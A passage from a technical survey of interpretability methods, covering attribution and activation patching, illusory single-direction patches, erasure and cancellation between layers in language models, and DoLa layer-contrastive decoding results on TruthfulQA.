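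The other occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later components. This can happen when a later layer removes part of what an earlier one wrote. Suppose the direct effect is 5.35 and the indirect effect is −4.35, so the true total is 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 23%, the estimated total is 0 and the component disappears from the ranking. If the direct effect is 12.2 times the total, overstating the indirect effect by 9% is enough to bring the estimate to 0.

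Kramár and colleagues measured those two ratios, 5.35 and 12.2, for two of the three worst misses that their correction fixed. The third component had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects could not have cancelled, although effects along two indirect routes might have. The correction repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the opposing effect breaks the cancellation, so the component shows up again.

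The two activations differ in this cancellation, and exact patching gives the right answer. For the toy model's category part, even exact patching would give zero, because the activations are identical. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter and check the top candidates with exact patches. This removes false positives but can't recover a component that the filter ranked too low.

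### Findings that change with the baseline

Recent studies have tested whether their conclusions hold with a different replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use different circuits for common and rare tokens. They ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models and found 75 circuits. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band. Adding these connections to the shared core raised accuracy on their own band by 0.016 to 0.029 more than on the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models.

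That result came from replacing the excluded activations with values from corrupted prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, the advantage was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. With means, it was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093). Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably came from the replacement method. The zero test is weak support for this, because zeros reduced the larger models to nearly chance performance and left little room for a difference. The test with means is more convincing, but an effect this small could exist without reaching significance.

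Whole circuits can also stop working when the replacement values change. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from corrupted prompts to find circuits for a programming task. When the excluded connections were instead set to their mean values, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper therefore compares circuit sizes only under one replacement rule and does not claim that a circuit works on its own with everything else set to zero.

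Other conclusions depend less on the replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models. They found that removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and feed-forward layers did little more damage to that task than removing another task's circuit. This held whether they replaced the removed components' outputs with zeros or with means.

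The method for scoring components had a larger effect, and changing it altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all distinct ones), whereas the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Measures of direct contribution alone can be even less reliable guides to causal effect. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which score replies during the training of other models. Nadaf compared each layer component's direct contribution to the reward with how much the reward changed after patching. The rank correlations averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways may compensate for patched components. The library offers noising, denoising and zero ablation, so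 users can compare them on the same components.

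## Patching a single direction: the dispute over illusory effects

Researchers often suspect that a piece of information occupies one direction within an activation, and they test this by patching only that direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_corrupted + [v · (h_clean − h_corrupted)] v.

Unlike patching the whole activation, patching a single direction v adds only the part of the clean-minus-corrupted difference that lies along v, and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was in the corrupted run. The result mixes the two runs in a way the model may never produce by itself.

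### When a part does more than the whole

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching one direction can change the output even when patching the whole activation does not. For a two-dimensional example, let the corrupted state be (−1, 0), the clean state be (1, 0) and the output be the second coordinate. The difference between the states is (2, 0).

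| Patch | Part of the difference added | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The first coordinate changes with the input but is *causally disconnected*, meaning that nothing later depends on it. The second coordinate could change the output but is *dormant*, because it has the same value in both runs. Patching along the diagonal adds half of the difference in the first coordinate to the second. The output becomes 1, which is an artifact of the subtraction, since both unpatched runs give 0.

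Patching along a direction at angle α to the first axis changes the output by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction mixes the two ingredients equally. This matters because researchers often find v by *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch changes the output as intended, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

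### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Feed-forward layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each one computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The hidden activation can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the layer's output.

In the task with John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues swapped the order of the names in the opening sentence. The correct answer stays the same, but the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers changes, because it depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Giving the model the wrong signal should make it answer with the repeated name.

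They trained one direction in the hidden activations of layer 8's feed-forward part, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They trained another in the residual stream after layer 8, which lies between the heads that send the signal and those that receive it. The test used new names and a new sentence template. The table gives the average share of the margin between the two names that each patch removed, with the share of answers it flipped in brackets:

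| Patch | Feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the feed-forward layer, the trained direction removed almost half the margin, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in both comparisons. (Later components read every direction of the residual stream, so "disconnected" there means only that the three name movers' attention queries ignore it.)

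A control with random weights is evidence against a learned mechanism in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, both to train the direction and to calculate the patch's effect, and found a direction that removed even more of the margin. They conclude that such directions arise mainly from the layer's position in the network. The residual stream carries information about name order into the layer, so some hidden direction will track it. The layer's output matrix can also write to any direction in the stream, so another hidden direction can reproduce the signal. They therefore expect the same problem in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating components.

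### Changing a fact where the model does not store it

Makelov and colleagues ran the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They trained a direction for each pair at the last token of the subject, which in this example is the landmark's name. Patching along these directions often replaced one answer with the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole feed-forward activation had a negligible effect.

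In a shorter conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the disconnected part, so its cosine with the remaining part was at most about 0.44. The part that changed the answer therefore varied much less between the two prompts than the part that had no effect.

This may explain why ROME, a fact-editing method from Meng and colleagues, can succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. ROME changes a fact by making a small edit to one feed-forward layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues prove that every single-direction patch has a matching weight edit that gives the same layer output at the patched token. They also approximated real ROME edits with single-direction interventions. Without the disconnected part, these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where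 1 means complete confidence in the new answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact.

### Telling the two cases apart

Makelov and colleagues use several tests to check whether a direction is part of the model's normal computation:

1. Remove the part of v that cannot affect the output, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. A large drop in the effect is a warning.
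2. Compare how much ordinary inputs vary along the disconnected part and along the rest. If they hardly vary along the rest, it is probably dormant.
3. Patch the whole component and see whether the effect remains.
4. Find out which components write to the direction in normal runs. For the residual-stream direction, only the S-inhibition heads' contributions depended on the order of the names.

They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update at a token passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass a feed-forward layer.

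### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes the developers of distributed alignment search, argues that activations naturally vary in directions the next matrix ignores, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part.

Their counterexample is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third hidden value carries the input to the output. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that value's direction, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it has only 20% of the original effect. If x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

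The drop occurs only because the remainder is shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the problem worse. But the patch formula then gives an output of exactly 5, so the good direction passes the test, as it should. The direction that the toy network was built to expose, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good direction keeps. The counterexample doesn't work as presented, but the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

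Patching all three hidden values also gives 5, so comparing against a patch of the whole activation doesn't help either. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. Calling it illusory therefore depends on treating the three original values as the network's real parts. The result in GPT-2 Small is less open to this objection, because patching the entire feed-forward layer did not reproduce the effect. A comparable rotation in GPT-2 Small would have to mix that layer with the residual stream around it.

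Wu and colleagues also think the experiment on name order found nothing. Its feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets about 91.6% right. They point out that removing half the margin can be a very small change, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

That example is far from the actual data, where the average margin of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that margin would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one layer at one token. Counting only flipped answers can also miss real contributions. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, directions trained in single attention heads of layer 8 flipped no answers, but a direction in the layer's combined attention output flipped about 48%.

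Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could succeed by producing one known answer without capturing anything general about recall. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, which says the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small data set. The name-order result is harder to attribute to overfitting because the test used new names and a new template.

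When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, their directions flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, so the two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 Small stores name order. Makelov and colleagues have shown that a successful patch does not prove that the model normally uses the patched direction. But Wu and colleagues are right that a patch can't be dismissed just because its direction has a disconnected part, and that a dormant pathway is still part of what the network can do.

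Another possible explanation is that the layer really uses two directions whose effects cancel, as in the last two rows of the numerical example. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it less likely because the effect also appears with random weights and because near-perfect cancellation in so many layers would be surprising.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the validated direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. A direction trained to have a large effect can therefore exaggerate how much a location contributes, even if the information there is genuine.

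### States the model never produces

The patched state (0, 1) in the numerical example never occurs in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states *divergent*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that some swaps of this kind leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In its experiments, three common methods produced divergent activations: mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

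Some divergence is harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing its value from 3 to 5 does not affect them, even if 5 never naturally occurs with the other coordinates' values. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway that natural states leave inactive.

Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes of states:

- Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
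- Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

Three units take the state as input, and the network classifies the state as A if their outputs sum to more than zero. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four states. The difference in means, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A only because the third unit is now active. A steering vector can therefore produce the intended answer by activating a unit that no natural input activates.

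Adding the same vector to the other B state also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that class A normally uses. So one vector can work by a normal route on one input and a hidden route on another, and an average success rate would not show the difference.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both inputs, the average of the two A states. It gives a total of zero, so the network no longer chooses A for either input. The correction therefore removes the normal route's effect as well as the hidden route's, because a point between natural states need not be natural itself.

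A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network chooses a third class when a context signal exceeds a threshold. For the first B state, the patch lowers this threshold from 1.25 to 0.75. A test that used only signals no stronger than 0.75 would miss this side effect.

Whether divergence matters depends on the researcher's goal. A hidden pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to change a model's answer, but it would invalidate an explanation of how the model normally reaches that answer.

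### Avoiding and detecting divergence

One way to reduce divergence is to penalise it while searching for the direction. Grant and colleagues penalised the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states with the intended properties. In an artificial classification task, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still worked more than 99% of the time. Lower divergence also predicted better results on classes left out of training. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate.

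They warn that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The two-coordinate example shows why, since the patched state (0, 1) has the same length as the natural states (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for parts of an activation that vary independently, without training them to have an effect. This would avoid the misleading diagonal, because the natural states have coordinates of (−0.71, −0.71) or (0.71, 0.71) along the two diagonals. Either coordinate determines the other, so the method would keep them together. For steering, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) replaces the straight path of a difference-in-means vector with a path along the curved surface that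 natural activations form.

Other researchers compare the patched activations with the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions kept the cosine similarity between the two above 0.99 and changed the activations' lengths by no more than 10%. This makes general disruption unlikely, but a small change along a dormant direction could still pass this check. The paper's comparison with the next token is more informative, because interventions there moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

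Nadaf's library measures distance relative to the natural variation in each direction, so even a small movement along a dormant direction can count as unusual. It labels an unusual patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. These labels are only a rough guide, because a successful patch is also supposed to have a large effect.

Such detectors are hard to evaluate without knowing which patches use hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a real model and adds pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The normal computation stays the same, and the researchers know which interventions activate the added pathways, so they can score each detector's answers as right or wrong.

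## One layer's output taken alone: writing, erasing and cancellation

Patching needs a second run for comparison, but a single run already contains a baseline for every layer: the residual stream just before it. If x_l is the stream before layer l, the *layer delta* is

c_l = x_{l+1} − x_l.

The delta is exactly what layer l added to the stream. The researcher needs no matched pair, and the earlier layers' outputs cancel.

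*Direct logit attribution* reads a delta through the output matrix, as the logit lens does with a whole activation. Let w be the difference between the output matrix's rows for two possible answers, adjusted for the weights in the model's final rescaling step, and let ρ be the number by which that step divides the stream. The margin between the two answers is then

M = (w·x_0 + w·c_0 + w·c_1 + …) / ρ.

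Each term w·c_l / ρ is one layer's attribution, and researchers can split it further by attention head or neuron. The terms sum exactly to the margin. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared this sum with the margins that two models produced and found an average discrepancy below 0.05.

Treating one term as that layer's share of the answer also assumes that whatever the layer writes stays in the residual stream until the end. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes information as persisting unless another layer deletes it. It also reports hints of deletion, in heads and neurons that seemed to read a direction and write its negative.

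Suppose an early head adds 3 to the margin, later heads read its output and write −2.7, and everything else adds 1. The margin is then 1.3. Attribution correctly credits the early head with 3 and ranks it first. But without that head, the later heads would have nothing to erase, so the margin would fall by only 0.3, to 1.

### A head whose output disappears

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, numbered from 0. They tracked how much of each component's output b remained in the later stream a, using the projection ratio

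PR = (a·b) / ‖b‖².

A ratio of 1 means the whole output is still there, and 0 means none of it is. For L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0), the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output and together removed a median of 90.7% of it.

To test whether these layer-2 heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what the heads copy, leaving their attention patterns unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's output being present in that input.

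Janiak and colleagues next measured the effect on attribution. At every position in 30 text samples, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much L0H2 and the erasing heads each contributed to the margin between them. The erasing heads also have other functions, which hide the relationship, and the raw correlation in the team's earlier forum post, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, was only −0.159. To isolate the part that depended on L0H2, they ran the erasing heads with and without L0H2's output and subtracted one result from the other. That part had a correlation of −0.702 with L0H2's own attribution and offset about 61% of it on average.

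This is less than 90.7% because that figure covers the whole of L0H2's output, while this one covers only the part that distinguishes two likely tokens. On average, then, some of the apparent contribution remained after layer 2.

Janiak and colleagues also looked for prompts on which the attribution would be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and L0H2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts of the same length, its attribution hardly changed. The same happened with three other prompts. They also ran the test on the four heads with the highest attributions for each prompt, and unrelated text changed those attributions greatly.

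L0H2 therefore wasn't responding to the cupboard. The forum post suggests that it mainly carries information about position. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios, which show that most of the head's output disappears. The test with unrelated text doesn't prove erasure by itself, because a head that always pushes towards "bottom" could still raise that token's logit. The team chose these four tokens because they line up with L0H2's output, so the prompts prove that attribution can mislead, but not that it often does.

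A newer experiment suggests that large discrepancies are common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 Small's design and removed the components with the highest attributions, 4, 16 or 64 at a time. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of their attributions. Erasure would cause such a shortfall, because removing an output also removes the later response to it. Self-repair by backup components would also cause one, and Oskin's totals don't separate the two causes.

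### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition between whole layers by calculating the cosine between the deltas of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. They report an average near −0.2 for adjacent layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. If two deltas have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

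The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. The next layer opposed the earlier layer's output more strongly when Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output in the stream, and less strongly when they reduced it.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose and reject". At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that don't fit. To see whether the removal is selective, they approximated the next layer by a matrix that gives its response to small changes in its input, then looked at the directions that contained most of the previous layer's delta. Along many of these directions the layer cancels its input (eigenvalues near −1), and along others it amplifies its input by half (eigenvalues near +0.5). The researchers say they did not test the propose-and-reject idea itself.

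If they are right, the negative part of a layer delta is informative, because it shows which ideas the model considered and dropped.

### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, give a less interesting explanation for most of the opposition. They split the next layer's output with a subtraction of their own. Let v be the previous layer's delta. They run the next layer's feed-forward part once as normal and once with v removed from its input, and measure how much each output points along v. As a fraction of v's length, the next layer writes

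A + C − D

along v. The three parts are:

- *Attention* (A) is what the layer's attention heads write along v.
- *Co-writing* (C) is what the feed-forward part writes along v even when v is missing from its input.
- *Damping* (D) is how much less it writes along v when v is present.

Adjacent layers cancel when D is larger than A + C. These are averages over layers in the first part of each network:

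| Model | Attention | Co-writing | Damping | Total along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.151 | −0.043 |
| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 |

GPT-2, one of Patrawala and colleagues' exceptions, damps the previous delta about as much as Llama-2-7B does, but it doesn't cancel overall because its attention and co-writing add more along v than the damping removes.

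### How a closed gate shrinks what it reads

Most recent models have a *gated* feed-forward part. Each of its neurons reads the stream z in two directions, g and u, and writes along a third, d:

output = φ(g·z) · (u·z) · d.

The factor φ(g·z) is the gate, which is open when g·z is positive and closed otherwise. A closed gate still passes a little, because the usual choices of φ are slightly negative, not zero, for negative inputs. For SiLU, the most common choice, φ(1) is 0.73 and φ(−1) is −0.27.

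Take a neuron that writes along the direction it reads, so that d = u, and let both have length 1. If the stream contains 2 units along u, the neuron adds 1.46 units when g·z is 1. When g·z is −1, it subtracts 0.54. The open gate has the larger effect, but in the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, 62–83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Between 53% and 91% of neurons wrote at least partly along the direction they read. Added together, the closed ones among these shrank the average direction by 10–47% per layer and accounted for 71–140% of the damping of the previous delta. (The share can exceed 100% because open neurons push the other way.)

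This mechanism would act on anything in the stream, whether or not it was a proposal from the previous layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan checked by substituting the same layer's delta from another token in the document. All ten models damped this unrelated delta slightly more than the token's own. They also repeated the eigenvalue test on Patrawala and colleagues' main model, Llama 3.1 8B, in its instruction-tuned version:

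| Direction tested | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Net response along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's delta | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's delta at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The mix of strong cancellation and amplification therefore appears for a delta that there was no reason for the layer to correct at this token. The token's own delta has more amplified directions, though, at 29% compared with 16%. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested whole directions, not individual concepts, so a layer could still remove "thousand" and keep "million" while its average response looked unselective.

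The opposition may also be weaker than first reported. Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran Patrawala and colleagues' released code on this model and found an average cosine of −0.123 over the layers where the effect is supposed to occur. Only the strongest pairs reached −0.2.

Damping changes what a layer delta contains. Suppose an earlier layer wrote v, and the next layer takes away 30% of it and adds something new, n. The stream then contains 0.7v + n, and subtracting the old stream gives

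n − 0.3v.

The subtraction removed v but left the layer's response to it, −0.3v. When read through the output matrix, this remainder lowers the scores of the tokens that v promotes, so the layer appears to select against them. Subtracting 0.7v would have left only n, so here too a coefficient of one is only a convention. But no single coefficient would work for every direction, because the feed-forward parts of the gated models shrank 62–78% of directions and amplified the rest.

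Much of a delta may be a routine response of this kind. Oskin fitted one fixed linear map per layer to predict the delta from the incoming stream. On new positions, the part of the delta along the predicted direction had 74% of the delta's length, or about 55% of its squared length. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model produced the same token in a median of 92% of cases across layers.

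### Training the leak away

To test the cause directly, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of φ to zero. A control model received the same text in the same order with φ unchanged.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Before | Control | Negative part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between adjacent deltas | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 |
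| Damping of the previous delta | 0.336 | 0.320 | −0.002 |
| Co-writing | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.082 |
| Loss on test documents | 2.685 | 2.723 | 2.888 |

The cancellation disappeared when the leak did, and three training runs gave very similar results. In a single run with Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine went from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control.

The altered models also predicted text less well, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats, but another experiment makes it unlikely that general damage removed the cancellation. Without further training, Dam and Gopalakrishnan zeroed the smaller half of the gate values in all ten gated models, most of them from closed gates. The average damping fell to 74–89% of its original level. When they instead switched off open gates at random until the loss was equally high, the damping stayed at 98–102%.

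Cancellation can also occur without closed gates. Pythia-160m has no gates, yet its adjacent layers cancel with a cosine of −0.155. Its damping comes from active neurons that write against the direction they read. In GELU-4L, attention heads do the erasing, so it needs a separate explanation too.

### A second subtraction that changes the sign

Dam and Gopalakrishnan adjusted the deltas in the training experiment before computing the cosines. They dropped the first token, whose activations can be enormous, set the five largest coordinates to zero, and subtracted each layer's mean delta over all tokens, a step that can reverse the result.

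Suppose one layer adds (2, 1) at the first token and (2, −1) at the second, and the next layer adds (2, −1) and (2, 1) at the same tokens. The cosine between the two layers' outputs is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 at each token, so the layers seem to reinforce each other. Both layers have a mean of (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the first token and the reverse at the second, so the cosine becomes −1 at both tokens. The positive cosine came from the mean that the layers share, and the parts specific to each token cancel exactly.

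Two of the sixteen models behave like this example or its mirror image:

| Model | Raw cosine | After subtracting layer means | After zeroing the 20 largest coordinates instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | +0.083 | −0.047 | −0.053 |
| ProSparse-7B | −0.218 | +0.058 | −0.255 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.015 | −0.170 | −0.119 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.172 | −0.182 | −0.190 |
| GPT-2 | +0.220 | +0.140 | +0.153 |

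Patrawala and colleagues had listed the Phi family as an exception, but Phi-3-mini does cancel weakly once the part shared by all tokens is removed. ProSparse-7B matters more for the explanation. It is a version of Llama-2-7B whose gates output exactly zero when closed, so they can't leak. Its feed-forward parts hardly damp the previous delta, and its raw cosine of −0.218 is negative because attention heads write against a component present at every token. The negative cosine therefore doesn't count against Dam and Gopalakrishnan, as strong cancellation without any leak would.

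Which version of the cosine to use depends on the purpose. The raw version describes how the stream as a whole changes. Centring limits the comparison to what varies from token to token, which is what propose-and-reject is about, but it also deletes anything a layer does at every token.

Other work interprets the sign of a cosine similarly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) takes the cosine between each layer's output and the whole stream, and interprets negative values as erasing features, values near zero as writing new ones and positive values as strengthening old ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) defines a model's effective depth by the point where this cosine turns positive. A component shared by all tokens could move that point. The damping result doesn't directly apply to this cosine, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan excluded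 the stream's direction from their measure of average damping.

### Making a layer delta usable

A delta still shows exactly which components wrote the final logits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* used a delta this way and found that fourteen heads in a Qwen model supplied half of the direct effect on the answer. Attribution credits the last component to write a result, even if an earlier one computed it, so the paper traced the sources separately by intervention.

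Attributions also carry some information about importance. In Oskin's model, a component's share of the push towards a token correlated at 0.60 with the damage from deleting that component. Attributions are more reliable near the output, where fewer layers remain to change what a component wrote. A write before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one in the last third kept up to eight tenths. But attributions also overstate the importance of late layers. The later half of the network received about twice as much attribution as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

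Three checks address the main ways an attribution can mislead. The easiest is to vary the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend prompts with different correct answers, since a head like L0H2 will appear to push towards "bottom" whatever the text. Subtracting a head's average attribution over unrelated text would remove this constant push, but it would also hide a constant push that does reach the output.

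Patching the component and measuring the model's answer captures the component's indirect effects as well as its direct one. The measure should be the difference between two tokens' logits, because removing components shrinks the final residual stream, and the model's rescaling step then inflates every logit. When Oskin used the raw logit of the predicted token on GPT-2, this inflation gave the measured effect of removal the wrong sign.

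The third check is to remove the earlier output from the later component's input, as Janiak and colleagues did, and as Dam and Gopalakrishnan did. If the later component stops writing the negative, it was responding to that output. To show that the response is specific to that output, the researcher also has to test an output from another token and a random direction, because a gated layer will shrink those too.

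The Jacobian lens makes part of this correction by first multiplying c_l by a matrix J, which represents the average effect of the later layers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix, so it assumes that later layers leave the write unchanged (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). If later layers always remove 90% of a direction, J shrinks it to a tenth. If they remove it only in some contexts, J gives the average, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that such an average need not resemble the model's behaviour on any particular prompt.

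## A late layer's predictions minus an early layer's

A researcher can turn each layer's activation into a prediction and subtract an early layer's prediction from a late layer's, instead of subtracting the activations themselves to get a layer delta. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this idea to generate text in *DoLa*, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". They hoped that generic fluency appears early in a model and facts appear late, so that subtracting an early prediction would bring out the facts. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in later layers.

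DoLa reads an early layer M with the logit lens and converts the logits into probabilities q_M. With q_N for the final layer's probabilities, the score of a token x is

F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x).

A softmax then turns the scores into new probabilities that add up to 1. The early layer can change from token to token. Within a chosen range of layers, DoLa takes the one whose prediction differs most from the final one, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

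JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is higher when a prediction is spread more evenly over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and ln 2 for predictions with no tokens in common. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that a large divergence marks a layer after which the model still adds facts.

They tested four sizes of the original LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. The best-known results are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In per cent, before and after applying DoLa:

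| LLaMA | True and informative | True | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

DoLa's headline result was a gain of 12–17 points in the share of answers that were both true and informative. But "I have no comment" counts as true and uninformative, so a model can raise this score just by declining less often. The 33B model gained the most, although its share of true answers fell. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DoLa raised the share of true and informative answers from 37.3% to 52.6% but lowered the share of true answers from 88.9% to 79.1%.

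The subtraction may not be the only reason for the drop in "I have no comment". DoLa also penalizes repeated words, and the prompt contains that phrase, so the penalty may have contributed. Chuang and colleagues tested the penalty separately on only two reasoning tasks.

### Two faults of a log-ratio

The formula comes from an earlier method that compares two models instead of two layers. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's, because faults such as repetition are more common in small models. It also reported two ways the score fails.

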